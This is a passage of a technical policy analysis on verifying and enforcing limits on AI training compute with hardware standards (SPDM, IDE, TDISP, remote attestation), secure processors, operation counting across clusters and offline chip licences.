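SPDM protects messages about the device, but the bulk data on the PCIe link needs IDE, which encrypts each packet and detects changes and replays. Intel (2022) describes link streams, which protect a direct connection between two ports, and selective streams, which run from one port to another through any switches in between without letting the switches read the data. A secure processor on a card would usually need a selective stream, because its traffic has to cross switches or the host CPU to reach the accelerator.

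Encryption doesn't help if someone reconfigures the accelerator after the checks. TDISP deals with this through four states, which AMD (2023) describes for its server CPUs:

- **Unlocked:** The host can change any setting. The device can work normally but cannot touch a customer's protected memory.
- **Locked:** The settings that affect security are frozen, and the customer's virtual machine can inspect them. The device interface cannot yet be used.
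- **Run:** The settings stay frozen and the device can read and write protected memory.
- **Error:** The device has detected a change or fault that threatens the protected data.

Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, lists a mismatched random number and an insecure link among the conditions that trigger a TDISP error message. Before the device returns to the Unlocked state, it must erase any private data it holds.

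In both Intel's and AMD's designs, the host's ordinary software carries the control messages but can't read or alter them, because a security module in the CPU encrypts them first. A governance system could similarly use the owner's software to carry messages between the secure processor and the accelerator, which could avoid the need for a new cable. That software could also block the messages, so the secure processor would have to treat missing messages as a failure.

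TDISP fits governance badly in one important respect, because it assumes that the host CPU contains the security module that locks and starts the device. When that module locks an accelerator interface, the interface records which encrypted stream belongs to it. In the Run state, the interface must reject attempts from any other stream to access its protected registers and memory, so it would reject such attempts from a secure processor on a separate card. A governance profile could build on TDISP's optional request for binding a direct stream between two devices, but the profile would still have to define when an outside inspector's device may use it and what that device may read.

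A secure processor on the accelerator's own die would avoid some of this. A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) adapted TDISP to components within one chip. The endpoints are fixed and the chip can isolate them internally, so SPDM and IDE become optional. The locking states remain useful in either case. But TDISP is an optional extension to PCIe (Solomon, 2023, *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*), so a buyer can't assume that a PCIe accelerator has it.

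### Getting the evidence to an outside verifier

So far the evidence has traveled only a few centimeters, between the processor and the accelerator. The rival government in the training example is on another continent and needs the evidence in a format its own experts can check.

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published an architecture for this called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS). An Attester produces evidence, a Verifier compares it with reference values and a policy, and a Relying Party acts on the result. In the training example, the secure processor would be the lead Attester and collect the accelerator's evidence along with its own. A jointly chosen inspection body could be the Verifier, and the rival government would be the Relying Party. The chipmaker would supply certificates and the expected firmware hashes. Nvidia already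 shares such hashes for its network devices in an IETF format called CoRIM.

In RATS, evidence can take two routes. In the passport model, the Attester sends evidence to the Verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the Relying Party. In the background-check model, the Relying Party receives the evidence and asks the Verifier to check it. The passport model suits a secret data center better because the rival never handles the raw evidence, and an inspector could carry the result out on paper.

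An isolated data center makes it harder to show that evidence is recent. The Verifier can send a random number for the device to sign, but that requires a message in each direction. A timestamp needs only one message, but the Verifier must then trust the device's clock. RATS describes both options and leaves the choice to the people who deploy it.

The evidence can take the form of an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardized in 2025. An EAT is a signed set of claims, such as the device's identifier, hardware model, debugging status and firmware measurements. A token can contain another device's token, so the secure processor could wrap the accelerator's evidence inside its own. EAT has no standard claim for the number of operations in a training run, so someone would have to define one, and a profile would have to make it compulsory.

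EAT's permanent device identifier could reveal more about a developer than its compliance with a limit on training, which is all it agreed to prove. Caliptra can put the same kind of identifier in its certificates, and a rival that collected these identifiers over several months could learn how many accelerators the developer has, when it moves them and which ones work together.

Anonymous attestation can hide which device signed. In Direct Anonymous Attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for the security chips in ordinary PCs, an issuer gives each genuine device a credential for a secret key f. The device then proves mathematically that it has a valid credential, without showing the credential or f. It can also include a pseudonym:

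K = H(b)^f

Here b is a label that both sides know, and H turns it into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from K to f. A device always produces the same K for the same label and a different K for a different label, which is close to what a compute treaty needs. If the label is "March 2027", the rival can count the distinct devices that reported that month and notice if one reports twice. In April every device has a new pseudonym, which the rival can't connect to its March one.

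With anonymous signatures, if the owner extracts a key from one device, reports forged with it will look like those of any other genuine device. A verifier that finds the stolen key can block it by calculating the pseudonyms it would produce, but the verifier may never find the key. Another obstacle is that SPDM's built-in signature schemes identify the signer, and the established anonymous schemes don't resist quantum computers.

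The easiest solution is to use an anonymous signature only for the statement that leaves the building. Inside the enclosure, the accelerator and the secure processor can identify each other fully with SPDM. Only the secure processor would need to sign anonymously, so the accelerator's maker wouldn't have to implement anything new.

### What accelerators and prototypes do now

Nvidia has gone furthest in commercial products. In its first generation of confidential GPUs, the CPU encrypted data in software and placed it in a shared "bounce buffer", from which the GPU copied and decrypted it. Nvidia says its later Blackwell generation can use the TDISP approach, which avoids the bounce buffer when the host CPU also supports it.

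AMD's 2023 paper covers only the host's side of the connection. Accelerators, including AMD's own Instinct line, must implement the device's side separately. Google said in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on TPUs inside protected enclaves, but Google designs, owns and operates those machines. AMD notes that SPDM and the device's vendor each define part of the format of a device's attestation report. So even two accelerators that complete the same sequence of messages may give a verifier evidence that takes different software and expertise to interpret.

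Academic prototypes show how much overhead a more uniform design might add. *ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, extends Arm's confidential computing architecture to PCIe accelerators. It gives each accelerator an unforgeable identity and assigns it to one virtual machine at a time. It also keeps the CPU's and accelerator's memory maps consistent, so a malicious host can't give them different views of the same memory. ACAI copies the data once per transfer and leaves encryption to hardware, whereas a transfer through a bounce buffer needs three copies and two rounds of encryption or decryption in software.

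ACAI slowed workloads by an average of 43.5% on a GPU and 12.1% on an FPGA, compared with running unprotected. These are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board, because no CPU with the new architecture was available. They are a poor guide to the exact slowdown on a production accelerator, but they suggest that it shouldn't be assumed to be close to zero. Work elsewhere on the machine slowed by only 3.8% and 1.9%.

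*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that looks more like an Interlock. It divides a chip into tiles, each containing a processor, an accelerator or memory, and puts a small communication unit between each tile and the network that joins them. The units control which tiles may exchange messages or read each other's memory. Once a protected program starts, the units lock their settings so that even the operating system can't change them. The operating system can only stop the program and reset the tile.

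Because the checks happen outside the processors, the same unit can protect an accelerator that has no security features of its own. Asmussen and colleagues built TeeM3 on an FPGA with two accelerators and report low performance overhead. The hardware that a user must trust shrank by a factor of 1.8, and the software by 3.42. This supports Petrie and Aarne's view that a small external component is easier to audit than the accelerator. However, TeeM3 is for single-board computers, such as those in robots and medical devices, which have far less internal traffic than an AI accelerator. Its protection also depends on everything on the protected tile being trustworthy, but in a governance system the inspector suspects the program running there.

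### When the owner is the adversary

Confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's operator, so the customer asks for the evidence and is harmed if it is false. In Intel's design, a virtual machine must check a device's identity, SPDM session, encryption keys and memory configuration before deciding for itself whether to accept the device. DMTF likewise leaves policy decisions outside SPDM.

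A developer that owns the data center and also runs the workload can tell its virtual machine to accept anything. It can leave the accelerator in the Unlocked state, where it still works normally for ordinary programs, or take it out of the Run state at any time. None of this is a failure of the protocol, which was designed to protect the developer from someone else. ACAI makes the same assumption about motives when it excludes denial of service by the host from its goals. A cloud customer who is denied service can switch providers, but an inspector can't, so a governance system has to notice missing evidence as well as false evidence, for instance by comparing the reports with a list of every registered accelerator and every hour of the year.

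The owner can also open the case. CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra to withstand attackers who probe the chip's pins, disturb its voltage or point electromagnetic equipment at it, but the threat model excludes attackers who remove the package lid or grind through the chip's layers. CHIPS Alliance also warns that an attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip by inserting a device on the wires to its memory. This is a problem for a retrofitted secure processor without an enclosure.

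In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted traffic between a CPU and its DDR5 memory and extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They used stolen keys to make an AI workload appear to run under Nvidia's GPU protections when it didn't. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their products. That may be reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but it would be a serious weakness in a treaty, and it is a reason not to rely on the host CPU's attestation of the accelerator. HBM is harder to tap because it sits inside the accelerator's package, but the secure processor and all the exposed wiring would still need a secure enclosure.

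SPDM proves that whoever answers has access to the right private key, but not that the answer came from the accelerator next to the secure processor. A dishonest owner could therefore cheat without breaking any chip, by connecting the secure processor to a genuine accelerator that sits idle, perhaps in another room, while an unmonitored one does the training. Cryptography alone won't prevent this, so inspectors would have to register each pair of chips and then use the enclosure, an Interlock or precise timing to establish that they are still together.

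Finally, one of the governments may have influence over the chipmaker, whose certificate is the basis for believing that a key belongs to a real accelerator. SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains, so an inspection body could also certify the accelerator's key. It would ask the accelerator for a certificate signing request, issue its own certificate and install it in a spare slot. The rival government would then no longer need to trust the chipmaker's list of genuine devices, but it would still need to trust that the chipmaker had built the chip honestly.

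DICE, SPDM and IDE therefore mainly need a strict profile with fixed options and meanings. TDISP needs a new role for an inspector, and defending against someone who physically possesses the hardware requires protection that none of these standards provides.

| Standard | What it supplies | What it leaves undefined for governance |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Keys that change when the firmware changes | Which firmware is acceptable, and what the chip computes afterward |
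| Caliptra | An open root of trust with signatures from both maker and owner | Protection against opening the package; who should hold the owner's key |
| SPDM | Identity, signed measurements and an encrypted session | The meaning of most measurements, compulsory commands, workload reports and proof of location |
| PCIe IDE | Encryption of PCIe traffic and detection of changes | An inspector's access to the contents; protection for NVLink and HBM |
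| TDISP | Settings that stay locked during use | An inspector's role; any duty to leave the Unlocked state |
| RATS | Roles and routes for evidence | Who fills each role, how recent evidence must be and what happens when it is missing |
| EAT | A signed format that can combine evidence from several devices | A claim for operation counts and a compulsory set of claims |
| Anonymous attestation | Proof that a genuine device signed, with optional pseudonyms | A place in SPDM, a post-quantum version and a way to discover stolen keys |

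## What would the accelerator have to report?

An encrypted session protects the accelerator's workload reports but doesn't determine what goes into them. The best source of data for checking a claim that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP depends on how much the verifier trusts the accelerator.

### Five sources of data

Petrie and Aarne list five things a secure processor could measure. One is the stream of instructions to the accelerator. This stream consists mostly of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out a step such as a large matrix multiplication.

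| Source | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Differences between makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Weights and intermediate results | That the accelerator returns its real memory | How each chip arranges data in memory |
| Instructions | Which operations the host requested | That the accelerator ran these instructions and no others | Large, because instruction sets differ and are often secret |
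| Network traffic | How accelerators combine their work | The NIC or other Interlock | Small on ordinary networks, large on links such as NVLink |
| Performance counters | Totals of operations, memory accesses and traffic | The circuits and firmware that keep the count | Large, in both units and categories |
| Power | How hard the chip is working, and perhaps the type of job | The sensor | Small, but each chip model needs its own calibration |

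Measuring power and network traffic requires the least trust in the accelerator, but it gives the least direct indication of how many operations the accelerator performed. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. An observer could easily notice that much power but couldn't tell from power alone whether the machines were training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

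Adding more signals helps. Classifiers that combine power, network use and accelerator activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested them on workloads that developers have deliberately disguised. Even a perfect classifier would show only that training took place, while the limit in the example is on the size of the training run.

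Performance counters come closest to the number the verifier wants. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic, but the figures that monitoring software gets are less direct. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, list the measurements that one Nvidia library provides for the H100's generation and later ones. They include how busy the matrix circuits are with integer, half-precision or double-precision work. A similar measurement in the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* is the fraction of clock cycles in which those circuits are active. Software has to convert this fraction into operations:

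operations ≈ active fraction × clock cycles × operations per cycle

The last factor depends on the number format. An H100 can do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same active fraction could mean about twice as many operations if the work is 8-bit. The list from Wassermann and colleagues has no separate category for 8-bit floating-point work. Security is also a problem, because firmware can access these counters and an owner who compromised the firmware might be able to change the count.

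Memory contents are the most informative and most sensitive source. Petrie and Aarne describe a method from Yonadav Shavit in which the secure processor takes snapshots of memory at random times and stores only their hashes. At an audit, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the model changed from one snapshot to the next. This requires little computing during the run, but it lets the auditors see the model. The developer could also keep the records sealed unless there is an incident, as airlines do with flight recorders.

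A verifier can use more than one source. A B200 accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an owner who reported an idle hour while the chip drew close to that much power would have to explain the difference. With each independent source, a cheating developer has another record to falsify and keep consistent with the rest.

### What management interfaces already report

Data-center operators already collect data from accelerators through two families of DMTF standards. Redfish carries management data over an ordinary network in a web format. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines compact messages for sensors and controls. These messages usually travel over MCTP inside the machine.

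In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (an early version of OCP's requirements), Blocker, Bodner and colleagues require sensors for temperature, power, voltage and health where the hardware has them, and expect an operator to be able to read them every second. They list counters only as a "future direction", for use in performance tuning. One reading per second would be enough for a running total of operations, because the total includes everything counted between readings, but much too slow to follow individual operations.

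DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* (2024) adds sensors for fan speed, clock speed and memory errors. It is a guide with an example model, so makers don't have to follow it.

Redfish has a longer list, and a 2025 version of DMTF's *ProcessorMetrics* schema includes fields for memory bandwidth, cache misses, errors, throttling and instructions per clock cycle. A verifier could multiply instructions per cycle by the number of active cycles to get an instruction count, but this would be a poor measure of computation because one matrix instruction can perform thousands of multiplications. The schema has no fields for operation counts, number formats or workload type. Only the record's name, type and identifiers are compulsory, so a product could comply without reporting any measurements.

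A verifier could therefore use these interfaces to learn that an accelerator ran hot for a month, but not that it was training a model. The interfaces were designed for operators, who want to know when a chip is about to fail and generally have no reason to suspect that its temperature readings are falsified.

Adding an operation count to the messages would be easy, because both standards leave room for makers' own data. Blocker and colleagues call such additions unavoidable and define a common envelope for them, with the maker's identifier, a message type and a length. The maker decides what goes inside, so two accelerators could send their counts in identical envelopes but count operations differently.

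Several CPU makers adopted PLDM but made "conflicting modeling decisions", according to DMTF's *Advancing PLDM*, and DMTF planned a further guide to make their models consistent. To avoid the same problem, a governance specification would need to define the meaning of each field from the start.

In 2023, Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* announced that the company was joining AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia to write common OCP requirements for managing GPUs. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* describes a resulting approach that sorts Redfish data into required, recommended and optional items. An operation counter could become a required item in such a profile.

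### Declaring the computation

A total of the compute used is enough for a rule about training compute, but not for a rule about how a developer trains a model, such as a limit on reinforcement learning. For rules of the second kind, the accelerator would have to report to the secure processor which operations it ran and how they relate to each other.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer declare the accelerator's operations. A declaration might state that the accelerator multiplied block A of its memory by block B and stored the result in block C, or that it sent block C to another accelerator. The linked declarations form a compute graph that shows how each piece of data was produced.

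A developer could declare the whole graph in advance, so that the secure processor can check it against the rules before the run starts. This static approach suits a model that performs the same steps on every input, but not a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, in which the data determine which 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used for each token (a short piece of text).

With dynamic declaration, the host CPU or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens. This also avoids the limit that Rice's theorem places on checking programs in advance, which is that no general method can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. A log of completed operations is simpler to check because every choice in the program has already been made.

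Declarations suit a common specification mainly because they don't depend on any maker's instruction set. Multiplying two matrices means the same thing on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU, although the machine code is different. The vocabulary could also be fairly small, since accelerators spend most of their time on a few types of operation. Engineers could build on StableHLO or ONNX, existing formats that describe AI models independently of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a declaration language and a system to check it would take about 20 person-years of work, and that tools to translate kernels into the language would take another four.

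The volume of data is a problem for large clusters. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each declaration takes 1 KB:

10 declarations/s × 1 KB × 100,000 accelerators = 1 GB/s

With a million accelerators, the rate would be 10 GB/s, more than a solid-state drive can write. This is a problem only if every secure processor needs the whole graph. Over a 90-day run, one accelerator's own declarations would total about 78 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive, while the full graph for 100,000 accelerators would total 7.8 million GB. The secure processors would therefore have to divide up the analysis and exchange summaries, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the weights.

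The estimate of ten kernels a second may also be too low. If an H100 running at its top 8-bit speed performed only ten matrix multiplications of equal size each second, each matrix would need about 46,000 rows and columns. With matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, the chip could perform 1,800 a second, and 100,000 accelerators would produce 180 GB/s of declarations. Compression should help a lot, because training repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for each batch of data. A developer could declare the sequence once and report only repetitions and changes. The specification would have to support this, or the logs could become too large to manage.

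### Recomputing a sample

A declaration is only a claim. If the verifier trusts the accelerator to carry out its instructions faithfully, the secure processor can compare the declarations with the kernels the accelerator received. Otherwise it can repeat a small part of the work:

1. The host or accelerator declares an operation and the location of its inputs and outputs.
2. After the accelerator finishes, the secure processor picks some of the output values at random.
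3. It reads the inputs that those values depend on and recalculates them.
4. It compares its results with the accelerator's.

The secure processor can check individual values in a matrix multiplication with little computation. When an accelerator multiplies two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, it performs about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. Each output value depends on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so the secure processor can check one value with about 16,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne would like a secure processor that can keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which does about 0.5% of the chip's work.

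A small sample can expose large-scale cheating. If a fraction f of the output values is false and the secure processor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false value is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the values are false, 459 checks give a 99% chance of finding one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 4,600 checks.

However, the sample only tests whether the declared operations happened. If a developer truthfully declares a job that takes up 60% of an accelerator's time and secretly uses the rest for another job, every sample will pass. To find the second job, the secure processor would have to compare the declared work with the elapsed time and power use, and require the declarations to account for every block of memory. Some time will always remain unexplained because accelerators often wait for data. An Interlock can make that time less useful by blocking any data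 that doesn't come from a declared operation. The hidden job could then use one accelerator but couldn't easily combine its results with those of thousands of others.

Timing is also a problem because an accelerator may overwrite its inputs soon after using them. A slow secure processor could then read the wrong data and raise a false alarm. Making the accelerator wait would avoid this but slow training. The check also fails if the result depends on something the secure processor can't read, such as a random number generated inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne leave these questions to future research, along with how well the method works if an attacker can falsify memory reads.

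Two other methods would require less from the accelerator. In one, developers can use the hardware only through an approved software framework, which has no commands for forbidden operations and records details such as the size of the model. That would be simple to check, but an existing framework such as PyTorch could contain security holes because it wasn't designed for this purpose. In the other, the secure processor classifies workloads using the accelerator's counters, power use and data traffic. A developer with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed, but governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that depends on keeping the classifier secret. Petrie and Aarne recommend these simpler methods for early deployment and dynamic declarations for ambitious research, which seems sensible.

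### What counts as one operation?

Makers would still have to turn a declaration into a number, and they could calculate it in several reasonable ways. Suppose an accelerator has to multiply 1,000 pairs of 8-bit numbers and add each product to a running total, and half of the pairs contain a zero.

| Counting rule | Operations reported |
|---|---|
| Count each multiplication and each addition | 2,000 |
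| Count a multiplication and its addition as one operation | 1,000 |
| Also leave out pairs that contain a zero | 500 |
| Also count 8-bit work at half the weight of 16-bit work | 250 |

The highest count is eight times the lowest, so a training run that counts as 10²⁶ operations under the first rule would count as 1.25 × 10²⁵ under the last.

The rule about zeros matters because many accelerators can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity support. The range of number formats is also growing. Microsoft describes four formats that it developed with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which use 4, 6 or 8 bits per value. These give makers common names for formats, but in each one a group of values shares a scale factor, so a counting rule would need to state whether applying that factor is another operation.

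The simplest common rule would count operations from the dimensions of the matrices. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix would always count as 2mkn operations, even if the chip skipped some of them. The accelerator would report a separate total for each number format, and the law or treaty would set a weight for each. Governments could then change the weights without asking chipmakers to change their hardware. However, developers who use sparsity to skip operations would get no credit for doing so. A chip that skips operations could also appear to exceed its normal top speed, so any check that compares operations with elapsed time would have to allow for this.

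Sampled recomputation has a related problem, because two chips that are working correctly can get different answers. Floating-point formats store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. An accelerator splits long sums among many circuits, and another maker's chip may split them differently.

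A specification could require one exact order of additions, but accelerator makers would probably resist, since they design their circuits around the order that runs fastest. It could instead accept any result within a tolerance that depends on the number format and the length of the sum. A generous tolerance would let a dishonest developer substitute a slightly different calculation. This would matter little for an operation count, but it could matter for a claim that the developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model. Integer sums don't depend on the order of additions if the totals fit in the available digits, so the secure processor could require an exact match for them.

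### Counting across a cluster

Once each accelerator has a reliable count, the secure processors need to combine the counts for the whole training run. Petrie and Aarne propose using the Interlocks to do this. Their method assumes that every Interlock can already track the operations on its own accelerator, whether from performance counters, kernels, power or another source.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
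2. The accelerator's Interlock creates a new session ID and starts a log in which the count for that ID is 0.
3. The Interlock updates this count as the accelerator works.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another one, its Interlock attaches the entire log.
5. The receiving Interlock adds any session IDs that are missing from its own log. Where both logs contain the same ID, it keeps the higher count.

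For each source s, the rule in step 5 is:

new count(s) = max(own count(s), received count(s))

The total is the sum of the counts for all sources. The log has to list them separately to avoid the double counting in the earlier example, where a single total turned 3,000 operations into 5,000. With A and B as the two accelerators, the methods compare as follows:

| Event | With a single total | With a log |
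|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A = 2,000 |
| B receives the data and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A = 2,000, B = 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A = 2,000, B = 1,000, total 3,000 |

The rule also makes repeated or delayed messages harmless, since an old count can never replace a higher one.

The total includes all work that could have affected the result, even if it didn't. If an accelerator serves customers for a month and then joins a training run without a restart, that month's work counts toward the run. The method can also miss relevant work. If an accelerator generates many practice problems for a model and sends only the best ones, the log includes all its work up to the point when it sends them. But if another accelerator produces nothing worth sending, its work never enters the log. The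 rules would need to state whether failed attempts like this count.

A long transfer creates another gap, because the accelerator can keep working after its Interlock has sent the log, and that extra work may affect the rest of the data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the Interlock add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. The Interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transfer ends. The error from the allowance doesn't build up, because other Interlocks keep the highest count for each source instead of adding the counts.

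The most obvious way to cheat, which Petrie and Aarne call laundering, is to bring in the results of earlier training disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the Interlock records a hash of all data from outside the cluster, and an auditor must later confirm that they inspected data with the same hash. The system could let in small amounts of unexplained data, as long as it logs the running total.

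Alternatively, the Interlock could accept outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain shows that the hash is old enough. Suppose the system halts every run at 10²⁶ operations and requires a delay of three months. A developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ operations, with nine delays between them, so the waiting alone would take 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop clusters from working together at the same time, because accelerators in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

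### Is it practical to send the log with every message?

Each entry in the log needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, plus one bit to distinguish accelerators from outside data. The count needs more than the ordinary 8 bytes because an H100 at full speed would overflow those in under three hours. A log covering a million accelerators would therefore take about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round up to 30 MB. Entries for outside data are larger because each hash is 32 bytes.

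They consider 30 MB insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. This is true for large transfers but not for small ones. A network connection like the ConnectX-8's, at 100 GB/s, can send the log in 0.3 milliseconds:

| Size of message | Time without log | Time with log | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 10 ms | 10.3 ms | 3% |
| 30 MB | 0.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 100% |
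| 1 MB | 0.01 ms | 0.31 ms | 3,000% |

A faster link would shorten all these times but leave the percentages unchanged. At 1,000 messages a second, the logs alone would use 30% of the connection. The receiving Interlock would also have to compare a billion entries a second, a heavy load for a processor that is supposed to be small and easy to audit. This is much less of a problem for smaller clusters. For the 16,000 accelerators that Meta used to train Llama 3, the log would be about 0.45 MB, which would still add 45% to a 1 MB message.

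So sending the full log with every message isn't practical for a very large cluster that exchanges small messages. Petrie and Aarne mention that intermediate devices could summarize the counts for groups of accelerators. Another option is to send new session IDs immediately, because they might reveal a link to another training run, but update the counts only once a minute. To be safe, each Interlock would count every accelerator as having worked at top speed since its last update. In a 90-day run, one minute is less than 0.001% of the time, so the overestimate would be tiny. With 1,000 connections, the updates would take 0.5 GB/s, or 0.5% of the network link.

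The log also contains private information. Anyone who can read it can count the accelerators in the run and see how much work each one did. The specification should therefore define both an encrypted log for other secure processors, which need these details to combine results later, and a short signed statement for everyone else.

### The conflict over memory access

Sampled recomputation and memory snapshots both require the secure processor to read the accelerator's memory. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing did not allow other companies' devices to do this. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several machines. Nvidia later extended confidential computing to a full rack, but that doesn't show whether other companies' devices now have access, because Nvidia could have done it with its own hardware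 while still keeping them out.

If the block remains, a developer must choose between protecting its model from theft and letting the secure processor check its work. Few frontier developers would give up the protection. O'Gara and colleagues list chip owners' privacy as one of the main open challenges for hardware-based governance, since a mechanism that leaks trade secrets could harm a developer more than the rule it enforces.

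Ideally, the accelerator would give an authenticated secure processor read-only access to specified parts of memory within the protected area. The developer could inspect the secure processor's open-source code beforehand. Only the accelerator's maker could add support for this.

The secure processor would then become an attractive target, because anyone who took control of it could read the weights. Restricting its output would greatly reduce the danger. At 1 KB a day, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 2.7 million years. But a limit on volume doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers in a model, which fits into a single byte. The statements that leave the building would therefore need a fixed form, with as little room as possible for extra information.

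The accelerator could also supply the samples itself. It would first send a hash of its results, so that it couldn't change them afterward, and then return only the rows and columns that the secure processor requested. The secure processor would have access to much less of the model, but the verifier would have to trust the accelerator to use the same data for the hash and the real computation.

Because of this conflict, the specification should not require memory access for every report. A basic report could contain operation counts for each number format, elapsed time, energy use and the amount of data sent and received. An accelerator could provide all of this with confidential computing switched on. A more demanding report would add the declared compute graph and sampled memory reads. Each signed statement would have to identify the type of report behind it, because a count that the secure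 processor has checked against memory deserves more confidence than one it has copied from the accelerator.

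## What could the secure processor make the accelerator do?

Workload reports can show that a training run has passed 10²⁶ operations, but to stop the run, the secure processor needs commands that the accelerator must execute. Stronger commands generally require more help from the accelerator's maker.

| Action | What the accelerator must support | Needed for verification alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or withhold a certificate | Workload reports | Yes |
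| Refuse a network connection | Nothing, if the secure processor is in the NIC; otherwise, outside control of its links or their encryption keys | No |
| Slow the chip | A limit on clock speed or memory traffic that the owner's software can't raise | No |
| Halt a job | A stop signal, with time to save the work | No |
| Refuse to start | A reset signal or startup check that the secure processor controls | No |
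| Disable permanently | Fuses or another destructive component | No |

Petrie and Aarne note that if a device only verifies, even its updates can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the rules used in the check. Nobody could shut down a data center through such a device.

Refusing a connection is the mildest form of enforcement, because the accelerator can still work alone. Permission to connect could also include a limit on bandwidth or time.

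A slowdown could affect the whole chip or, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, a single capability such as memory transfers. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock processor features. But a large cluster slowed to 1% still has a lot of computing power. A hundred thousand slowed H100s would match a thousand running at normal speed, which could reach 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 19 months. A slowdown would therefore work better when combined with a limit on connections.

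The specification would have to set how much warning the developer gets before a halt. Sending all 288 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory over a 100 GB/s connection takes about three seconds, so a few minutes should be enough to save the work if the storage system can keep up. Refusing to start is closer to what chips already do, since many won't run firmware without a valid signature, but it has no effect on an accelerator that is already running.

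Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through it, which would require no change to the main chip. Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently under high voltage, would have to be part of the chip's design. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material that would burn critical components.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the secure processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This seems right, because otherwise someone who broke into the secure processors could destroy every accelerator those processors control. The specification should define what happens after tampering but include no command to permanently disable an accelerator.

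### Permission that runs out

An owner can defeat a halt command by blocking it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that an "off" signal can't be reliably sent to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown location. The same problem exists inside a server, where an owner could cut the wire between the secure processor and the accelerator.

It is safer to make the accelerator depend on continued permission. In Petrie's off-switch design, each security block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. A valid licence raises the allowance and each operation lowers it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. A separate secure processor could do something similar by sending an authenticated "continue" message every few seconds, but the accelerator's maker would have to add a circuit that stops the chip when the messages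 stop.

An offline licence applies the same idea to an outside authority. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version that existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update. With a secure processor and the minimum firmware version that Petrie and Aarne added later, it could work like this:

1. The operator sends the licensing authority the accelerator's device ID, by email or on a storage device if necessary.
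2. The authority decides whether to approve further use. It signs a licence containing the device ID, a licence number, an expiry date or usage allowance, and the oldest firmware version it will accept.
3. The secure processor checks the signature, the device ID and its own firmware version. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It permanently records the number and lets the accelerator work.
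5. It tracks the remaining time or allowance and warns the operator before the licence runs out.
6. If no new licence arrives, it slows or halts the accelerator, depending on the agreed rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licences as a key risk. The signature on a licence prevents forgery only while the signing key remains secret, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

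Recording the licence number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A chip could burn a one-bit fuse for each licence, but Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. Quarterly licences would need 20 bits over five years, while daily ones would need more than 1,800.

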